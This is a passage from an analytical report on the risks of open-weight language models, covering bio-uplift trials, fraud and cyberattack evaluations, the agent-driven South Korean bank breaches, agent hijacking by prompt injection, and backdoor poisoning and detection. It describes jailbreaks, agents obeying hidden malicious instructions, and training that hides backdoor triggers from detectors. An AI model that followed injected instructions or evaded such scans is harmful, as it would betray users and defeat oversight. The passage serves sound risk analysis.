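A higher success rate in a trial doesn't raise the risk of an attack by the same proportion, because an attacker also needs the intention, materials, equipment and a way to avoid notice. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. This is informed guesswork, although the forecasters' estimates came closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers.

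Novices may also be the wrong people to study. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone amateurs gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, but are then limited by their skill. Organised groups can pool expertise and equipment to act on the same information. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they already know so much, but a modest improvement could matter more because they have specialists and advanced laboratories to use it. A result for students in Massachusetts is weak evidence about any of these groups.

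More trials would help, but they suit closed models better than open ones. METR (2026), by a co-author of the Active Site trial, proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers do before each release. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. A closed provider can release a model, wait for the next trial and tighten its safeguards if the results are bad. METR acknowledges that this plan doesn't work for a release that nobody can reverse. Developers of open-weight models have to get the evidence before release or accept more uncertainty.

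### Fraud, phishing and propaganda

In fraud and propaganda, the text itself can cause the harm. A model without tools can write a false invoice, a message from an invented bank employee or a hundred versions of a political rumour. A person or an ordinary mailing program can then send the text.

Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious it is remain limited. They also report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at influencing and manipulating people in experiments. These findings show that misuse happens and that the text is good enough for the purpose, but not how many of the same people would have succeeded without a model, or how many needed one that ran locally.

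The available records don't reliably show whether offenders prefer local or hosted models. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports of people misusing language models to write phishing messages. A provider can find such cases by monitoring its own service, so some offenders evidently use hosted models despite the monitoring. Nobody can monitor local use in the same way, so most detected cases could involve hosted models even if most offenders had moved to local ones. The 10a Labs survey found explicitly malicious applications built on open models, but an application may have no users or may run on somebody else's server.

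Whether writing limits an offender depends on the type of fraud. In mass phishing, a criminal writes one message and sends it to thousands of people, so the writing was never a large part of the work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone sends 100,000 emails, 1,000 get past the filters and 1% of those deceive the reader, which makes 10 victims. If a model's better writing raises the success rate to 1.2%, there are 12. If a better filter then halves the number of emails that arrive, there are 6. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters and operating systems can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. However, a model might weaken this defence by wording every message differently.

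Writing is a much larger part of the work in scams that give each victim personal attention. Weeks of friendly conversation take up the scammer's time and require a language the victim understands. A model can draft replies to many victims and translate them. Writing is plausibly the bottleneck in these scams, so a model could increase both the number of attempts and the success rate. Without a scaffold to send the replies, someone still has to copy each one into a messaging service, which slows the work.

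For propaganda, the bottleneck is distribution. A thousand posts achieve little if few people read them, so the operator also needs accounts, an audience and a way past the platforms' moderation. Tse and colleagues point out that hosted providers can watermark or otherwise label their models' output, while local users can avoid or remove such labels. They argue that this makes AI-written propaganda and phishing harder to detect and trace, which lowers the cost of large campaigns. The argument is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how reliably hosted providers label their text and how often platforms check for the labels.

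### Laptop-sized models and the largest open ones

The largest open models are more likely than small ones to raise the chance that a difficult attempt to cause harm succeeds. A new model small enough to run on a laptop usually adds little to the best help available, because stronger open models are already public. It mainly increases the number of people who can get free, private help offline.

The people who most need help making biological weapons are the least able to run the best open models themselves. Tse and colleagues argue that the misuse risk of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This barrier reduces the risk from lone amateurs but doesn't remove it, because they can use Kimi K3 through a company that hosts it, or rent the hardware. A hosting company can filter requests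 and ban users, but a group with its own servers faces no such check and may also have the laboratory skills that amateurs lack.

The Active Site trial may now be more informative about small models than about large ones. Its participants used the best closed models of mid-2025, including GPT-5 in the last weeks. Gemma 4 26B, running on a Mac, has since matched GPT-5 overall in *AgentFloor*. If it helped with biology about as well as GPT-5, a novice with a laptop could expect the modest benefit that Hong and colleagues measured. That is a large assumption, because *AgentFloor* didn't test laboratory knowledge. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model in OpenAI's release, for harm, but they warn that even small open models could reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace.

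There is therefore strong evidence that language models help novices answer difficult biology questions, but only weak evidence that they help novices complete the laboratory work. The tests of gpt-oss and Beam give some reason to think that those releases added little beyond what open models could already do, but they don't measure the combined effect of all open releases. Trials with novices provide almost no evidence about how much models help experts. Misuse for fraud is well documented, and a small model can probably write most of the text an offender needs, but the records don't show how much harm local models have added.

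A new laptop-sized model used only for text is therefore unlikely, at present, to add much to the risk of biological attack, though it could plausibly add modestly to fraud. The same conclusion would be premature for the largest open models, because the best laboratory trial tested weaker systems and the newest planning trial was too small to be conclusive.

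## Cyber attacks with and without an agent

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that using open models to search automatically for software flaws added little risk. Models have since become much better at attacking software, but most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which the model ran as an agent. A person with a text-only model can use some of this ability, but probably not all of it.

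An attack on a computer system involves several kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit. A vulnerability is a weakness in software, which can be found by, for example, reading the code. An exploit is a way to use a known weakness to make the software do something its owner never allowed. The attacker then has to use the exploit on a real system, and often has to get from there to the machine that holds the valuable data.

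### Asking for advice and handing over the job

Suppose someone wants to use a local model without tools to help them break into a company's network. They can paste in code and ask what is wrong with it, or ask the model to write a program, which they then run themselves. They need to know which results to paste back and when to distrust an answer, and they have to stay at the computer throughout. With an agent, they state the goal once, and the scaffold can repeat its loop hundreds of times overnight.

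An agent matters less for finding flaws, because reading code is a text task. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that in targeted tests of finding vulnerabilities, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Claude Mythos, a closed model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI concludes that models were already very good at finding flaws before Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and that the clear advance with Mythos Preview was in developing exploits.

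Finding out whether an exploit works requires running it. One test described below gives a model up to 300 turns to exploit each of 41 flaws. A person could relay all those messages by hand, but very few would.

Retrying also changes the odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 5%, someone who gives up after three attempts has a 14% chance of succeeding, while an agent that makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance. The formula overestimates the attacker's chances against a single well-guarded company, because early failures can alert the defenders. It is more accurate when an agent tries many companies, since defenders at one company rarely learn of a failed attack on another.

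### Seventy narrow tasks and one simulated network

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper covers the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The first half of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

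GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, these models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

In the second half, each model attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking.

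AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one, partly because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It is also unclear why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, a better scaffold or more training as an agent might get it past step 11 without teaching it anything new about hacking.

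Both halves of the study require the model to have some way to act. Epoch AI describes AISI's narrow tasks as challenges in which a model must exploit a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", and the network attack differs in being much longer. The study therefore doesn't compare text-only use with agentic use or measure how much a text-only model would help a person.

The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

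| Work | Closed model | Cost | Open model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full network run | Opus 4.6 | $85 | GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| One full network run | Opus 4.5 | $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. At these prices, one run with Opus 4.5 would cost as much as about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra runs help an attacker only if some of them get further than the average, because repetition gains nothing if the model always stalls at the same step.

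Open models improved quickly after this. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 later in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In one of its ten runs, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps. With one success in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but the result shows that an open model can complete the attack.

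The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one. It has no human defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a working attack route and let the attacker start inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A good result on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model could successfully attack a bank with a competent security team. However, AISI made very little effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so their scores are probably slightly too low.

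### Thirty refused questions and ten accepted tasks

CAISI, which is part of NIST, had published a wider evaluation earlier in July, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI staff downloaded the model's weights, ran them on servers they rented, and measured how well the model could hack and how often it refused to.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 single questions about attacking computer systems, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. This is close to text-only misuse, and the model refused most of the questions, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which tended to make the answers less detailed. But when CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an agent on 10 exploit-development tasks, it never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns.

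The wording of the requests is a likelier explanation for the drop in refusals than the use of an agent. Many security tasks are legitimate or criminal depending on who does them, so CAISI gave each of the 30 questions a clearly malicious purpose, but the exploit tasks had no such framing. CAISI did not test single questions with an innocent framing, and a text-only model might have answered many of those too.

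Safeguards in open models have done little to hinder other testers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, but complied after a few retries. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. All these tests left the models' trained refusals in place, but a determined user would remove them.

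### From partial exploits to complete ones

The 10 exploit tasks came from ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, described in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each task, the model receives a version of V8 with one of these flaws, and the fix for it. Automatic checks then look for up to 16 capabilities, which range from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. The score is the share of capabilities the model achieves, so unfinished exploits get partial credit.

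CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and three closed models on all 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI did the same for Kimi K3. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it published its own results, including those eWeek reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
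| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |

A model can get a middling score without producing a single complete exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the top capability, the ability to run any code, while the best closed models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2, at 21.4%, is therefore much further behind those models in practice than the ratio of the scores suggests.

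The closed models' scores in CAISI's tests also overstate what most criminals could get from those models. CAISI switched off their filters to measure their full ability, but the public versions have filters, and Mythos Preview was not on general sale. A weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one with filters.

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap sharply. KrASIA reports that its score was more than double the 24.4% that Z.ai gives for GLM-5.2, although both have the same base model. The gain therefore came from later training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was still better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them deeply or carrying out complete operations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports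 that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them under a licence with few conditions.

Later findings support Z.ai's figures. The House Committee on Homeland Security, which investigated Chinese open-weight models with another congressional committee, describes a September 2026 report by an American AI developer. The developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, Z.ai's former name, could build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks released so far. The committee doesn't name the developer or the model, but the date suggests that the model is GLM-5.3.

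Neither the committee nor an American competitor of Z.ai is a neutral source, and the paraphrase gives no details of the test. Still, the finding is believable, because Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 is within three points of CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. In May, Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, expected models of that level to become widely available within six to twelve months. If Z.ai is right about GLM-5.3, it took a little over three months.

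Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, which places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, is harder to reconcile with this. Mythos Preview was only about four months old when GLM-5.3 appeared, so a gap of that size at launch would put GLM-5.3 below it. The most likely reason for the difference is that Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, while the American developer's finding covers only exploits, and a model can catch up in one skill while still trailing overall. For someone deciding whether to publish weights, the index may be less informative than the model's performance on the skill that could do the most damage.

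Developers of open-source programs often publish the code for a security fix some time before the finished update reaches users. Epoch AI also reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the updates arrived. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 per exploit. This is better evidence of real danger than a score on old flaws, because users did not yet have the fixes.

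### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean banks and other financial firms. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls the breaches the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The breaches have become a standard example in arguments about Chinese open-weight models, though much about the models' role is still uncertain.

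The breaches are well documented. Shinhan Bank reported that about 25,000 customers were affected, with names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits exposed, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. Park reported in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026) that South Korea's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records by 14 October. The regulator still described the attacks as "suspected" to be the work of AI agents.

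Much of the evidence about AI concerns ARTEX, an open-source program from China that automates penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX is a scaffold that needs a language model to choose its actions. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korean investigators found traces of ARTEX. The American security company CrowdStrike also concluded that the attacker had used ARTEX, after finding servers used in the attack. It published this finding on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

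The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold. This is one company's analysis, though it is based on files from the attacker's own servers.

The attacker's identity is much less certain. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the person speaks Chinese and wanted money. In one of the Claude Code sessions, the user asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, but had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that the police had not ruled out an organised group.

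| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone took customer data from several banks | Banks and the regulator | Established |
| The attacker used ARTEX | Korean investigators and CrowdStrike | Well supported |
| A DeepSeek model did most of the work behind it | CrowdStrike | One company's analysis |
| The attacker is a 26-year-old in Guangdong | A CV request on the attacker's server | Unverified |
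| The attacker ran the model on their own hardware | No published evidence | Unknown |

The unknown in the last row matters most for the debate about restricting weights. A program like ARTEX can send its requests to a model on the same machine or to a company that hosts one. If the attacker used a hosting company, the attack didn't depend on a private copy of the weights and the company could have intervened, but nobody could have if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. The Hong Kong server that CrowdStrike identified as the attacker's main base could have been used with either setup, so it doesn't settle the question.

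It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack easily. But the regulator found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it reviewed, and its chairman admitted that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". A skilled person might have broken into some of the same systems by hand. An agent may have helped most by searching many firms for weaknesses at once, which would fit the number of firms breached within days.

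CrowdStrike later described a larger campaign that used the same scaffold, ARTEX. In *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), it attributes the campaign to a hacking group linked to China, which combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations and got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work because the attackers had left their control server exposed. The transcripts are good evidence that agents took part, but no government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings, and the evidence again does not show where the model ran.

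### Server hardware and rented access

The strongest open models for hacking don't fit on a home computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre GPUs. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion parameters, but KrASIA describes an unchanged base model, which would imply 744 billion, the same as GLM-5.2. At 4 bits per parameter, the formula in the first section gives about 160 GB for the lower figure and 372 GB for the higher one, both too much for a gaming card or a laptop with 128 GB of memory. If the lower figure is right, rounding the weights further might make the model fit, but would reduce its quality.

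The results for exploits and simulated networks are therefore weak evidence of what a model on a laptop can do. The security start-up AISLE, cited by Epoch AI, reports that small open models can recognise some serious flaws in code. That helps a person who already knows what to do with a flaw, but completing a 32-step attack requires much more.

Hardware limits local use more than it limits attacks, because a criminal can rent access. AISI estimates that a full network run costs $46, which almost anyone can afford. A company that only rents out GPUs would usually see much less of what its customers do than one that hosts the model for them.

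### When the agent is the target

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to take control of someone else's agent. Each model handled emails, calendar entries and documents in a simulated office. The testers hid malicious instructions in all three, set four goals for the attacker, and chose the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks for each case.

None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious goal and one place to hide the instructions, so the ranking could change in a broader test.

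The result against public attacks is encouraging but risky to rely on, because an attacker who wants to hijack a particular company's agent can write a new attack, as CAISI's system did. If the agent uses an open-weight model, the attacker can also download the same weights and practise on a private copy, where they can fail repeatedly without the company noticing.

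## Risks and protections for those who run the model

A local model can also harm the person who runs it. A hospital that summarises patient records on its own server doesn't have to send them to a provider, but it takes on the work of checking the model, updating the software and securing the machine. The main risks are faults in the weights or software and unsecured network access.

Removing the model's tools and disconnecting the machine protect against different risks. A model without tools, such as a text-only chatbot, can't act on a fault in its weights, but it may run on a server that anyone on the internet can use. Disconnecting the machine keeps data from leaving it and outsiders from reaching it, but a coding agent on an offline laptop can still delete files.

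### What stays on the machine

When someone runs a model on a disconnected computer, their prompts, files and answers stay on that computer. No provider can read them or lose them in a breach. The provider of a hosted model may promise not to misuse the data, but the user has to trust that promise and the provider's security.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open and control. Nolan (2025) reported in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* that the database contained over a million lines of logs, including chat history and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it promptly after hearing from Wiz. DeepSeek had also just released the weights of its R1 model, and the exposure did not affect people who ran those weights themselves, because their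 prompts never went to DeepSeek.

A downloaded model also stays the same until its user replaces it. An organisation can test one version and keep using it, whereas a hosted provider can change or retire a model at any time. However, if researchers find a fault in the weights and the developer publishes a better version, users have to hear about it and install it themselves.

Running a model locally reduces the number of parties that hold the data, but it doesn't necessarily make the data safer. A chat program may save conversations on the disk, where a thief or a malicious program can read them. A small clinic may also be worse at securing a server than a large provider with a security team.

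### Triggers hidden in the weights

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a backdoor can therefore pass ordinary tests. An attacker can plant a backdoor by "poisoning" the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, so the attacker may not need access to their systems.

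Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly four books' worth, and made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

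The finding means that a developer can't rely on a huge training set to dilute poisoned data, but it doesn't show that an attacker could put a useful backdoor into a finished assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also planted a trigger that switched a model from English to German, and found that further training on clean text gradually weakened its effect.

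Closed models are vulnerable too. In another experiment, the team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo so that it would comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

Users of open weights face an additional danger because anyone can modify a model and upload the result. 10a Labs counted thousands of altered models on Hugging Face, which come from many different people a user may know nothing about. Downloading the original developer's file avoids this danger, though the developer may still have trained the model on poisoned data.

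A backdoor in a disconnected text-only model can produce a false summary, bad advice or insecure code, but this does harm only if a person believes or uses the output. The same backdoor is more dangerous in an agent. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) showed that a backdoored model with access to memory and the web can send a user's stored personal information to an attacker.

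### Looking for a trigger nobody knows

Finding a trigger by trying every possible phrase is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers, and testing a million of them a second would take about 32 years. Researchers therefore look for traces of the trigger in the weights or in the model's internal activity.

One approach to finding backdoors, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, lets the suspect model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it will reproduce some of the poisoned material it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor related to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model with another model, made that text stand out, but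 the text revealed only the trigger's general subject.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a way to search a model's weights for a backdoor's trigger without running the model or knowing whether it has a backdoor. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the token that the method ranked highest was part of the trigger. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty meant to hide the trigger from the search. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but no longer ranked first overall. An attacker who knows how the method works can therefore defeat it.

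Even a user who finds a trigger may not be able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. Some internal features identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Turning off certain other features did suppress it.

Detection has improved, but a clean scan can't prove that a model is safe. Researchers planted the backdoors in these tests, and the models Khilar searched have around 360 million parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Open weights at least let users run such a search, which customers of a closed model can't do.

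### Insecure code after political prompts

A model can contain a harmful association that nobody planted. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike tested the raw weights, so the effect could not have come from any filters in DeepSeek's app.

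The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and added a phrase, irrelevant to the task, about who the code was for. Without the phrase, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

The Tibet figure is less precise than it looks. CrowdStrike tested 121 variations and ran each of the 50 tasks five times per variation, so a rate of 27.2% means 68 of 250 programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 variations, a few could differ by that much through chance alone. The pattern across several related subjects is therefore better evidence than any single figure. CrowdStrike also used a language model to judge the code. This model identified vulnerable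 code with 91% accuracy, measured against a human's scores on 85 answers.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike used several of the sensitive terms in a prompt asking R1 for a complete web application. The application had a working sign-up form and an administration panel, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced much less serious flaws.

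CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. More likely, political training taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and this affected its work in general. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. A programmer will notice a refusal but may not notice a missing security check.

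A programmer can review a text-only model's code before using it, but a coding agent may install the same code on a live server before anyone has read it. R1 is now almost two years old, and CrowdStrike's result doesn't show whether DeepSeek's newer models have the same problem. CrowdStrike warns that any model could have similar biases and advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it.

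### Agents that obey a stranger

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that included tests of agent hijacking. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio doesn't show how often agents followed the malicious instructions, since 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% would both produce it.

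According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran these tests on downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's own service, so running the model locally would not have removed the weakness. Removing the model's tools would have prevented the harms, because each one required the ability to send messages, run programs or reach stored passwords, and a text-only model could at worst have misled its reader.

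At least one newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, is harder to hijack. It withstood every public attack that CAISI tried in July 2026. American models can also be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each model.

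The models differed sharply in how often they failed, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Someone choosing a model for an agent therefore has good reason to look for hijacking tests of that exact model.

### Unsafe files and faulty programs

A model file should contain only data, but some formats also allow code. Python's pickle format, which developers once commonly used to share models, can carry instructions that run when someone loads the file. Newer formats such as safetensors and GGUF are designed to store weights without executable code. This removes the simplest attack, but the programs that read these files can still have flaws.

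Ollama, a popular free program for running models locally, had a security flaw in the code that loads GGUF files. NewMaxx (2026) reports that the security company Cyera disclosed it on 5 May 2026 under the name "Bleeding Llama". Anyone who could reach an Ollama server over the network could read parts of its memory without a password, including other users' conversations and secret keys. Ollama's developers had fixed the flaw in February, in version 0.17.1, but the release notes didn't describe the update as a security fix, so many operators never realised they needed it.

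In April 2026 researchers also disclosed flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows, which did not properly check the digital signatures on updates. An attacker could exploit this to run code on the user's machine without the user noticing.

Keeping a model text-only doesn't protect against these attacks, because the attacker uses the software around the model, which already has permission to read files and use the network. Disconnecting the machine helps much more, because outsiders can't reach the server and the updater can't download anything. Malicious code that arrives inside a file could still damage documents, but it couldn't send them to anyone while the computer remained offline.

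### Local servers open to everyone

Strangers can use many models that are supposedly private. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting makes it available to the internet. An employee might do this to use an office model from home and forget to add a password.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study published in January 2026, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. SentinelLABS is the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and it worked with Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines. Many of the servers were online only briefly, and 36% appeared in a single observation. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for most of the activity. Cyera later estimated about 300,000, a figure NewMaxx cites. The two counts may have used different methods, so they don't prove that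 the number rose, but the problem evidently persisted into May.

Strangers can use an exposed server to write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense, even if it runs a text-only model. If the server runs an old version of Ollama, they may also be able to read the owner's conversations. DeepSeek's hosted users suffered the same kind of leak, although each private server holds far fewer records.

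Tools make an exposed server much more dangerous. If the owner has connected the model to company documents, a stranger may only have to ask for a project summary or any passwords in them. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the exposed servers advertised support for tools. The share that could actually use them is probably lower, because a model can support tools without anyone having connected one to it. SentinelLABS considers exposed servers with working tools and weak access controls the most serious risk it found.

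The remedy is ordinary server security, such as restoring the default setting or requiring a password. The owner has to do this because no provider manages the server. SentinelLABS notes that many of these servers are on home networks, where investigators may see the problem but be unable to identify or contact the person responsible.

### Whether Chinese origin is itself a risk

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and some American politicians treat this as a danger in its own right. The House Committee on Homeland Security argued in November 2026 that a company adopting a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of its developers, who increasingly answer to Beijing. It warned that a model's behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation focused on Airbnb,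 DoorDash and the owner of the programming tool Cursor. These companies had used Chinese models for jobs such as customer assistance and coding.

The argument is much stronger for a service hosted in China than for weights on a user's own machine. The table compares three ways of using the same DeepSeek model.

| Where the model runs | Who receives the prompts | Who can change the model | Biases trained into the weights |
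|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Remain |
| An American hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company | Remain |
| The user's disconnected machine | Nobody else | The user | Remain unless the user retrains the model |

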